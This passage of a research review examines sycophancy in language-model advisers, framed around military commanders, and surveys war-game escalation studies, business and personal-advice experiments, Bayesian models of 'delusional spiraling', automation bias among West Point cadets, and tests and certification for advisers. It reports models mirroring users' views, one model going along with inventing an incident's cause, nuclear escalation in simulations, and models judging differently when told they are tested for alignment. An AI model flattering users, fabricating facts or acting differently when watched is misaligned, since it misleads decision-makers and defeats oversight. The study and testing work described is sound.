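Researchers have put language models into simulated crises since at least 2024, mostly to see whether they escalate. In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simulation in which eight such nations started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the models escalated early and unpredictably. In another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted with changes to the scenario.

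Later studies also examined the advice that models give to particular countries. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that advice on escalation varied with the model and with the country it was advising.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75% of those with one. Payne describes it as apparently passive in the open-ended games, yet willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline.

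A deadline is part of the text that a model responds to, even though it puts no strain on the model. The general's 03:20 call might therefore affect an AI adviser's output as well as his own judgment. Payne's evidence for this is limited, because there were only 21 games and the scenarios differed in more than their deadlines. The models were also playing the leaders, so they had no user whose opinion they could adopt.

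*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of nuclear recommendations. It asked eight models to choose a course of action for a state in 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the state and some of the wording. Each model answered every prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers and to threaten to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

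The models often answered identical prompts differently. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If the general's adviser were this inconsistent, a single alarming brief would be poor evidence that the general's opinion had caused the alarm.

Jensen and colleagues also added sentences stating that the situation threatened the state's survival and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. These additions increased the share of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, and made no significant difference for the other five models. A threat to survival is a fact that could justify a stronger response, so these increases are not evidence of sycophancy.

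In the benchmark's scenarios on arms control and on acquiring nuclear weapons, every prompt includes a local official's opinion. This is the closest the benchmark comes to testing the effect of a user's own view, but Jensen and colleagues could not measure the effect of the official's opinion because no version of the prompts omits it. Models may also answer differently when a prompt looks like a test, a problem that *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) examines.

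None of these simulations varied a commander's opinion while keeping the warning data fixed, which is what the general's case would require.

### Advice to a superior with a plan

Two studies of business advice tested how models respond to a superior's view. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a model advised a vice-president on whether to keep investing in an earlier choice or move the money to another division. When the vice-president proposed to keep investing, the model supported him in 28 of 500 cases after good results and in none of 500 after bad ones.

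This is evidence that models don't always defer to a superior. But management textbooks warn against putting more money into a failing project, and a model may recognise that error from the way the problem is set up, whereas the general's data have no such familiar answer.

In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) gave four models deliberately flawed instructions. One, for a product meant to address global loneliness, defined "broad market adoption" as 100 users in the first month. Another required converting half of a company's bottle customers to tubes without losing any bottle sales. The last was to invent the cause of an incident to meet a client's deadline.

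Only Claude 4.5 Sonnet challenged the definition of market adoption. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 accepted it. Gemini and Claude challenged the impossible sales target, while GPT pointed out the problem but tried to work around it, and DeepSeek went along with it. Every model except DeepSeek refused to invent a cause. The study used one scenario for each kind of flaw, so its 12 results are too few to rank the models.

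The flaw that most models accepted, a target of 100 users, was the least obvious one and is also the hardest to classify. A manager is entitled to set a low target, so working toward it could be legitimate deference. The models' fault would be not mentioning that 100 users is far short of broad adoption. The study also had no neutral version of the request, so its results can't distinguish sycophancy from a failure to notice the problem.

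Exercises with real military staff raise the same difficulty. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a US Army War College exercise in July 2025 in which students drafted a response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor their AI tool mentioned Taiwan. The scenario did not mention it either, so the tool may have missed it for the same reason the students did, rather than because it stayed within their view of the problem.

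Ozturk Birim and colleagues also had Gemini advise on 30 ambiguous business problems, first as written and then after experts had cleared up some or all of the ambiguities. A second model scored the advice from 1 to 5. When the experts resolved all the ambiguities, the score for respecting the problem's constraints rose from 3.2 to 4.5, but the score for "actionability", meaning clear steps that a manager could carry out, did not change significantly. Most of the advice already scored high on actionability, which left little room for improvement. Even so, the general would learn little from the clear steps in a brief about how well the adviser had understood the situation.

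## What agreeable advice does to the person who receives it

A slanted brief does harm only if it changes what the commander believes or does. Kwik predicts that agreement may strengthen a bias the commander already has and, over time, may lead him to trust the adviser more than its record justifies. No published experiment seems to have tested either prediction on commanders. Researchers have studied similar effects in civilians, with conflicting results. In some experiments, agreeable chatbots made people surer of mistaken views, but in another, an agreeable chatbot moved people's choices away from their initial views.

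### Advice on personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. One set of questions consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had voted that the writer of each post had behaved badly, but the models endorsed the writer's conduct in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. Overall, the researchers estimate that the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did.

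They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as someone whom Reddit readers had blamed for a dispute. They read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or sided with the readers, then rated how right they felt they were. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an agreeable or a less agreeable chatbot. The agreeable replies raised the ratings by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and by 25% in the real ones. They also reduced people's willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. A single exchange produced these effects, though they were weakest in the experiment that most resembled ordinary use.

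Neither a warm, human tone nor telling participants that a person had written the reply made a significant difference to either result. A dry, official voice would therefore probably not protect officers. It might make matters worse, because agreement had a stronger effect on participants who thought the source was objective. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* adds that participants rated the agreeable and less agreeable chatbots as equally objective. The agreeable replies rarely told users outright that they were right, and mostly used neutral, academic language.

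An exploratory analysis in the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) suggests one way the advice influenced people. The agreeable replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often. An adviser that left the enemy's likely reaction out of its review of a plan might influence a commander similarly.

The three experiments show that agreeable and less agreeable replies lead people to different conclusions. None included a group that received no advice, so they do not show that people who consult an agreeable chatbot end up surer of themselves than people who consult nobody. They also measured feelings and intentions rather than later behavior.

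### Confidence without progress

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths explain how agreeable evidence could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. In their model, a person has some initial evidence *d*₀, picks a hypothesis in proportion to how likely she thinks it is, and tells a chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would give her new evidence from the world as it is. The sycophantic one gives her evidence *d*₁ of the kind she would see if her hypothesis were true. She doesn't know this and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Averaged over the hypotheses she might state and the evidence she might receive, her belief in any hypothesis *h* stays where it was:

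E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

Suppose 100 officers have read the same inconclusive reports, and each thinks it 60% likely that the far bank of a river is weakly held. If their answers match those odds, 60 tell the adviser that the bank is weakly held and 40 that it is strongly held. Once the adviser has given each officer enough evidence that agrees with their answer, the 60 are almost certain that it is weakly held and the 40 are almost certain that it is strongly held. Their average belief is still 60%, so the group has become more confident without learning anything.

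Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds they guessed the rule, such as "numbers that rise by two", and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence that fitted the true rule.

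| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| Instructed to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

Even with random sequences, seven in ten participants did not find the rule. The random sequences helped mostly by lowering participants' confidence in wrong guesses, and the general who misreads a grass fire as an attack would need the same help. In a fifth version, the chatbot praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% found the rule, so praise did no more harm than the default chatbot's choice of examples.

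It is less clear that the default chatbot was adapting to each participant. After 2-4-6, 8-10-12 is an obvious sequence to show whatever the person has guessed, so a chatbot that always continued the pattern might have produced similar results. The difference in discovery between the confirming and contradicting versions was also too small to rule out chance. The task was a five-minute puzzle with nothing at stake, which is very different from a decision about an attack.

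### Misleading a perfect reasoner with true facts

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates 100-round conversations about a question with two possible answers. In each round, the simulated user states one of the answers, choosing each with a probability equal to her belief in it. The chatbot has two new facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot tells her one of them at random, while a sycophantic chatbot tells her whatever will most increase her belief in the answer she has just stated, and may invent it.

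When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the false answer. Even when it was sycophantic in only one round in ten, users became that sure of the false answer significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot.

Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but didn't remove it. If the user favours the wrong answer, an impartial chatbot gives her a fact that supports it 40% of the time. A sycophantic but truthful chatbot can choose between two facts, so it can give her a supporting one 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). Her confidence in the wrong answer therefore tends to grow, which makes her more likely to favour it again in the next round. If she favours the right answer, the sycophantic chatbot gives her a supporting fact 84% of the time. Users whose beliefs differ slightly at the start therefore tend to move toward certainty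 in opposite answers.

Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped only partly. The warned user estimates how sycophantic it is and discounts what it tells her. She quickly noticed very high rates of sycophancy, but rates between 10% and 50% still led to more false certainty than an impartial chatbot did. A sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth misled the warned user more effectively than one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth is harder to detect statistically. The brief in the false-alarm case likewise misled the general without containing a false sentence.

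The simulated user has no other source of information, whereas a commander has patrols, sensors and a staff. The simulated conversation also runs for 100 rounds, which a planning staff might reach over several weeks but a general with four minutes to spare would not. Chandra and colleagues suggest that their approach could also describe powerful people surrounded by yes-men, in which case the danger would not be limited to software.

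### An agreeable chatbot that moderated choices

The strongest evidence against the expected harm comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave about 1,500 American adults a series of decisions drawn from 30 that economists often study. Some had correct answers, such as estimating a tax bill or revising a probability after new evidence, while others depended on taste or conscience, such as how much money to send to a stranger.

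Each participant faced ten decisions and first said which way they leaned. They made some of the decisions immediately, and the rest after spending two and a half to four minutes with one of two versions of a chatbot. Each conversation began with an editable, prepared message that stated the participant's leaning. Of the considerations the ordinary version raised, 62% favoured that leaning, compared with 77% for the version instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning.

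To see whether the chats made people more extreme, the researchers compared participants who had leaned opposite ways on the same decision. Without a chat, the two groups' final choices were about 1.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely choices vary) apart. After a chat with the ordinary version, the gap was 0.22 smaller, or about a fifth. Both groups moved toward the middle by similar amounts. The estimates showed a smaller gap for 25 of the 30 tasks, though only ten were statistically significant even by a lenient standard. The more sycophantic version left the gap almost unchanged.

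Few researchers expected this. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive the groups apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann argue that useful information outweighed the flattery. Someone inclined toward a risky investment has probably thought less about the arguments against it, so a few of those may affect her more than many familiar arguments in favour. On tasks with correct answers, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The researchers found no sign that extra thinking time explained the result. A reaction against obvious flattery doesn't explain it either, because the more sycophantic version should then have moved people further from their leanings, and it did not.

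The balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than the chatbot's expressions of agreement did, and flattery predicted them least. This fits the number puzzle results, where praise mattered less than the choice of examples.

The explanation is plausible, but most participants were probably facing these decisions for the first time, with a few dollars at stake, so their leanings may have been weak and easy to shift. Moving away from a leaning is also an improvement only if it was mistaken or too strong. The lower errors on tasks with correct answers suggest that the shift helped there, but there is no such check for matters of taste or conscience.

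### Why the results differ

The findings conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared agreeable advice with less agreeable advice, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no advice. People who consult an ordinary chatbot may end up less extreme than if they had decided alone, yet more extreme than if they had consulted a candid one. Conlon and Schwardmann's data suggest this, since extra sycophancy removed nearly all the moderation. The comparison with no advice matters most to an armed force deciding whether to use an adviser at all, but one choosing between two advisers needs to know what it would lose by buying the more agreeable one.

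The studies also measured different things, and a chat can moderate a person's choice while making him more certain of it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who had used the ordinary chatbot were more certain that their final choice was best, by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with correct answers and 0.12 on the others. Some of that certainty was justified, because their accuracy had improved. The more sycophantic version raised certainty further but tended to reduce errors less, though the difference in errors was not always significant. Batista and Griffiths predicted that people would become more certain than their accuracy justified, and a commander in that position may see no reason to check the reports again.

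The amount of new information in the advice probably explains much of the rest. The number-puzzle chatbot could offer only its examples, and the chatbots that discussed personal conflicts had only the user's side of the story. But Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot could explain probability, taxes and investment to people who knew little about them, and more than a third of the considerations it raised went against the user's leaning.

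An adviser with seven reports that the general hasn't read could have just as much to tell him. If it leaned toward his view only as much as Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot did, he would probably hear about the fire or the annual exercise, and might be better off than with no adviser. But the sycophantic brief in the false-alarm case left out both, leaving almost nothing that could moderate his view. A commander who had already read every report would have less to learn from the adviser, so more of what he got from it would be agreement.

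### Trust that the adviser has not earned

Kwik's second prediction concerns trust. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants trusted the agreeable models more and were more willing to use them again. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated a more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both findings could hold if people like some agreement but dislike too much. If so, an adviser that officers keep using would probably be moderately agreeable, and in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, moderate sycophancy was harder to detect than extreme sycophancy.

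There is less evidence that this trust grows. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week experiment in which 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. People generally preferred to ask friends and family for advice. The sycophantic chatbot reduced that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral one. The change appeared early and lasted throughout the experiment. It came mostly from people feeling understood, and increased certainty did not explain it.

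People may instead trust an assistant too much from the start, with nothing to correct them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an always-right model 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the always-right model 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%, but the researchers found no real difference between the two. Reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of errors. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

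These models argued for assigned answers, not for whatever the participant already believed, so the experiment measures misplaced trust rather than sycophancy. Its result is still worrying for military advice, because a commander may never learn what an enemy intended. Even when he does get feedback, it might not correct his trust, because an adviser that echoes a commander who is usually right builds up a good record, which makes it much harder to recognise than a model that is wrong every time.

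### Over-reliance and the West Point experiment

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a system's advice that should be followed. Heavy reliance is sometimes warranted. F/A-18 pilots, for example, keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more safely than they could (Kahn, 2025, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*).

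Kahn argues that the main risks of military AI come from how people use it, and that putting a human in the loop creates a false sense of security. This account fits over-reliance well, since that is a fault in the user, but sycophancy is a fault in the advice and would remain even if every user trusted the adviser exactly as much as it deserved.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) measured over-reliance and aversion in 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from a nine-country survey. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

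In the easier rounds, where participants could check the picture against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of all trials and the civilians in 9.0%, including trials where the recommendation was right. Counting only trials with a wrong recommendation, and adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% and 18.2%. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the source had been extensively tested as when told that it was still being tested. Among the civilians, there was no clear difference between the two descriptions.

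Cadets and civilians failed to follow correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials respectively. But these figures may be too high. The cadets' 516 trials are close in number to the 524 easier rounds in which the design would have produced any AI advice, so they probably include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right and kept his answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

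The comparison between cadets and civilians also has weaknesses. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were volunteers, and they were better at the task, answering 77% correctly in practice against the civilians' 52%. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better judgment but acknowledge they can't prove it.

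The experiment's biggest limitation for studying sycophancy is that it counts over-reliance only when a cadet changes an answer to match wrong advice. A sycophantic adviser encourages a different error, in which a cadet starts with a wrong answer and keeps it because the adviser agrees. The experiment couldn't record this error. An over-reliant commander with such an adviser might even look independent, because he would never change his mind to match its advice.

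The two faults multiply each other's effects. In the earlier mirroring model, an honest adviser endorses a commander's wrong view 10% of the time, and one that mirrors him half the time endorses it 55% of the time. Suppose he rereads the reports after every objection and half of the agreements, and that rereading always reveals his mistake. His mistake then survives 5% of the time with the honest adviser and 27.5% with the sycophantic one. If he becomes more trusting and rereads them after only one agreement in ten, the survival rate rises by 4 percentage points to 9% with the honest adviser, and by 22 points to 49.5% with the sycophantic one.

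Agreement may make the recipient less careful. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion. Aversion to the adviser could add to the damage if the recipient dismissed its occasional objections, which are the most informative part of its advice.

### Senior commanders under time pressure

None of this evidence comes from senior commanders, who may be more or less susceptible to agreeable advice than the people studied. A general has more experience than a cadet, has a staff who can contradict him, and knows he will have to answer for the result. Training may also help him, if that is what explains the cadets' results. But he may have spent weeks forming his view and announced it to his subordinates, so he has more to lose by changing it than someone choosing between investments in an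 online study. In some ways he is more like the people who discussed their own conflicts, because the adviser is commenting on his conduct as well as the facts.

Time pressure could make agreement more harmful. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had a few minutes with the chatbot, about as long as the general has in the false-alarm case, but they had no other duties and no alarm sounding. Their chatbots wrote about 160 words per conversation. If information moderates people, a shorter brief leaves less room for the contrary facts that would moderate the general. The general also has less time to read the original reports. The cadets resisted wrong advice within seconds, but they were checking one picture against a guide, which is much easier than checking a summary against seven reports.

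Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments on officers in the middle and later stages of their careers. To measure the effect of sycophancy, these experiments would also have to include advice that agrees with an officer's mistake. Serving colonels and generals could receive a file of reports whose correct interpretation the researchers know, state which way they lean, and then decide with a candid adviser, an ordinary commercial model, a human staff officer or no adviser at all. Some would have four minutes to decide and others an hour. The cases would include officers who lean mistakenly toward alarm, mistakenly toward calm, and correctly. The researchers would record each officer's decision and confidence, and whether he opened the original reports.

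If officers corrected more of their mistakes with the ordinary model than with no adviser, Conlon and Schwardmann's result would extend to them. If they corrected fewer and felt more confident, Kwik's first prediction would have direct support. Testing the prediction about trust would take months of repeated use, in which officers learned some decisions' outcomes late and never learned others, as happens in service.

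## Vetting an adviser and reducing the fault

Experiments on serving officers would show how much harm agreeable advice does. Before issuing a particular adviser, an armed force also needs to know whether it defers to its users. Testers can find out by putting the same case to the adviser repeatedly in fresh conversations, which they couldn't do with a staff officer, who would remember the first time.

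### The same evidence with opposite leans

The basic test gives the adviser three versions of a case, all with the same reports. In the first, the user simply asks how likely an attack is. In the second, he adds that he believes it is an attack, and in the third, that he believes it is a false alarm. Suppose the adviser answers 20% to the neutral question, 35% to the user who expects an attack and 10% to the user who expects a false alarm. The last two estimates are 25 percentage points apart. Compared with the neutral answer, the user's belief in an attack raised the estimate by 15 points, and his belief in a false alarm lowered it by 10. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, testers have to run each version many times and compare the averages.

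On yes-or-no questions, the test measures the mirroring rate directly. Suppose the adviser mirrors the user's view at the rate *s* and otherwise gives its own assessment, which is "yes" on a share *q* of the questions. It then says yes with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*q* to users who lean toward yes and (1 − *s*)*q* to users who lean toward no. The difference is *s*. For example, an adviser that says yes 80% of the time to users who lean toward yes and 30% of the time to users who lean toward no has a mirroring rate of 0.5. The test needs no answer key, and it detects mirroring that average accuracy doesn't reveal.

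Testers need many cases to establish that an adviser's mirroring rate is low. If an otherwise consistent adviser gives the same answer whichever way the asker leans on 60 different questions, testers can be 95% confident that its mirroring rate is below 5% on questions of that kind. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, they need about 300 questions with no changed answers.

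The cases should also resemble what officers type. *Pander Score* (2026) calls for test prompts balanced among users who doubt a claim, users who believe it and users who are unsure. Its prompts also vary in length and tone, with some written as rushed fragments with typos, and they include requests for finished documents such as memos. A military test would need the same range, because a general writing in the middle of the night doesn't phrase questions as carefully as an examiner.

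Averages can hide sycophancy even in a well-balanced test. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested models on 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over when to wash the dishes. The prompts for each dispute contained both parties' accounts in full and differed only in which account was labelled "my side" and which "their side". Qwen2.5 7B favoured the account with the user's label in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 favoured the user on average but leaned against the user in a minority of disputes. If an adviser flattered one general and contradicted another for no good reason, its average shift could be zero, so testers should report the spread of the shifts as well as their mean.

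### SWAY

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turned the comparison of opposite leans into a score. They choose one of two possible answers as the reference and add a sentence to the prompt that nudges the model toward it or away from it. The score is

*S* = log₁₀ [(*P*(reference | nudged toward it) + *τ*) / (*P*(reference | nudged away) + *τ*)]

Each *P* is the share of prompts on which the model gives the reference answer, and *τ* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A score of zero means the nudges made no difference. At 0.3, the model gives the reference answer twice as often when nudged toward it as when nudged away. A negative score means the model tends to move against the user.

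The researchers gave six models 500 prompts from each of three collections and required one-word answers. The nudges ranged from "maybe" to "certainly".

| Type of question | Highest average score | Lowest average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who is at fault in a personal dispute | Mistral Large 3, 0.52 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.13 |
| Which of two written answers is better | Mistral Large 3, 1.35 | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.25 |
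| Debates, such as whether video games make children smarter | Gemma 3 4B, 0.66 | Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.06 |

Most scores were positive, and they generally rose with the user's certainty. Imperatives such as "Consider that it's certainly A" had the strongest and most consistent effect, and they are close to how a commander gives guidance to a staff.

The size of a score depends partly on *τ*. Mistral scored 5.97 for one kind of imperative, and with 500 prompts a score can pass 2.7 only if the model never gives the reference answer when nudged away from it. Mistral must therefore have gone from giving the reference answer about 93% of the time when nudged toward it to never giving it when nudged away. That is a dramatic change, but the score is so high because Bhalla and Gligorić set *τ* at one in a million. Taken literally, it would mean that Mistral gave the reference answer almost a million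 times as often after one nudge as after the other. With *τ* at one in a hundred, the score would have been about 2.

*S* also depends on the choice of reference answer. If a lean raises an adviser's "attack" answers from 1% to 10%, *S* is 1. If testers count "no attack" answers instead, the same change is from 90% to 99%, and *S* is 0.04. The difference in percentage points is nine in both cases, so it is a better measure for rare events such as missile attacks.

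SWAY also treats every shift as unwarranted, because the nudges contain no facts or arguments. That is reasonable for an anonymous user's opinion of video games, but a commander may know something the adviser doesn't, and his opinion can then be evidence.

### When the adviser should change its estimate

Suppose an adviser puts the chance of an attack at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the commander says he thinks the attack is real. He has independent evidence, perhaps a call from an allied warning centre, and his statement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The odds become 1.5 to 4, so the adviser should raise its estimate to about 27%.

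Raising the estimate from 20% to 70% on the commander's word is not justified. That would move the odds from 1:4 to 7:3, which requires a likelihood ratio of more than 9. If he has seen only the reports that the adviser already has, his opinion adds no evidence and the estimate should stay at 20%.

Testers can build this distinction into their cases by stating where a commander's opinion comes from and how accurate such opinions have been. Suppose a commander uses sources separate from the adviser's and is right 60% of the time, whether he expects an attack or a false alarm. His opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. An adviser that weighed it correctly would put the chance of an attack at 27% when he expected one and 14% when he expected a false alarm. A test that penalised every shift would wrongly mark this 13-point gap as sycophancy.

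Leaning toward the commander's opinion can accidentally move an adviser closer to the right answer. Suppose a new radar report should raise the adviser's estimate of the chance of an attack from 20% to 50%, but the adviser raises it only to 35%. If the commander expects an attack, his opinion might move the estimate to 45%. *BASIL* compared models' answers with those given by Bayes' rule and found that social pressure usually reduced the error of models that had updated too little. A commander who expected a false alarm would instead increase the error by pulling the estimate further below 50%.

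Some evidence suggests that models weigh the source of a claim. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four recent commercial models multiple-choice questions with an added claim that a wrong answer was right. The models followed a claim more often when the prompt described its source as more accurate. An expert or a textbook swayed them far more than the user did, though an unsupported claim had more effect when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

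The models that deferred less to users also deferred less to reliable sources. In a further test, half of the claims were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When a source described as trustworthy made the same claims, the rates were 27% and 98%. An armed force that measured only deference to users would prefer Opus 5, and might then find that it gave too little weight to a reliable patrol report. Opus 5 may have been surer of its own answers, but the buyer would still need to test deference to both users and reliable sources.

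Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. This made little difference to how often the models followed the user's false belief, which supports the view that they give too much weight to what users tell them and counts against the view that they are seeking approval. However, the researchers told the models in both cases that their score depended only on being correct, which may have weakened any tendency to please. Under either explanation, an adviser whose estimates follow the commander's hopes lacks loyalty to the mission, if such loyalty is a matter of behaviour.

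Whether an adviser was reasonable to change its answer depends on what it had been told, even if the new answer turns out to be right. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tests for excessive stubbornness with 1,000 questions that a model first got wrong. The user then suggests the correct answer and adds "I am not sure". A Qwen model trained with the study's proposed method accepted 79.6% of these corrections, which the study counts as a success. But the user offers no evidence, so a model that accepts whatever a hesitant user suggests would get a perfect score. A better test of openness would give the model a report that supports the correction.

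### What the tests can miss

Researchers who test for sycophancy don't agree on what they are measuring. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, found five approaches in the literature: describing the user to the model, asking "Are you sure?", planting misleading keywords, pairing a picture with a false caption, and having a second language model judge the answers. These methods test different things, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the others. An adviser might keep its answer when a general asks whether it is sure, but still defer to him when he states his view at the start.

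Batzner and colleagues also object that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. This matters less for a military adviser than they suggest, since an estimate that shifts toward what the commander hopes can mislead him whether or not he notices. But testers can't tell from comparing percentages whether an officer would be misled when "families are returning" becomes "some civilian movement is possible". They need officers to read such answers and write down what they think the answers mean.

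Models can also behave differently because they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), Maxim Chupilkin asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, given forecasts of success, public support, casualties and cost. In half of the prompts, he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values." Average willingness fell from 20.72 to 7.29, and it fell in every model. The most influential factor also changed, from the probability of success for 17 of the models without the sentence to civilian casualties for 12 with it.

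This experiment measures sensitivity to being tested, not sycophancy, because no user expressed a view about going to war. It is uncertain how that sensitivity would affect a paired test. All versions of a case look equally like a test, so a general drop in warlike answers would largely cancel out when testers compare the answers given to users with opposite leans. The gap between those answers might still shrink if a model handles evidence more carefully when it detects a test. Testers could guard against this by rerunning real exchanges from an adviser's logs with the user's opinion removed or reversed, but only once the adviser is in use.

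Reply length may also matter. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that when a user challenges a model's answer, the balance between abandoning correct answers and fixing wrong ones depends on how much the model can write before it answers again. An adviser that passes a test with long replies might fail when a general wants a one-line answer, so testers should use the reply lengths that officers will use.

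### Certifying an adviser for one role

The PRP certifies people for particular kinds of position, and such test results could be used to certify advisers in the same way. A certificate would name the exact model version, its standing instructions, the data it can read and its task, such as summarising intelligence for brigade planning. A certificate for that task would not cover missile warning, where even a mirroring rate of 0.05 could make false double warnings six times as common. Brigade planners usually have days to check a summary against the reports, so their adviser could be allowed a higher mirroring rate.

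Certification would lapse whenever any of these changed, much as an Air Force member of the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) needs a fresh check after a long absence. Chupilkin warns that companies can change the models behind their services without notice, and he stored an identifier with every answer. The Pentagon's requirement to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release leaves little time for re-evaluation, so testers would need an automated set of cases ready before each release. They would also need to keep part of the set secret, because a developer could train a model to pass cases the developer had seen.

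Users would have a duty to report faults, as members of the Personnel Reliability Program do. But an officer is more likely to notice an objection that annoys him than agreement that pleases him, so his reports would probably catch contrarian advice and miss sycophancy. Someone outside the unit should also rerun a random sample of the adviser's logged exchanges with the commander's opinions removed.

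In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend logging, legible records of a model's reasoning, and a named person accountable for each engagement. They point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision aids. They also want the Pentagon to buy systems that "reliably follow the intent of their commanders and operators". A test of this would have to define intent as the aim of the operation, because defining it as the answer the commander hoped for would reward sycophancy, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways themselves list as a fault.

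Officials could suspend an adviser whose answers shifted too far in the logged sample, as they can suspend a PRP member over a doubt. It would lose its advisory role until testers had run the full set of cases, but staff could still use it for translation. To withdraw it permanently, officials would need written reasons and a second official's agreement, and it could return only after its developer had fixed the cause and it had passed the tests again. The second official would also protect a candid adviser from a commander who was tired of its objections and wanted a more agreeable one.

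### Where the comparison with people fails

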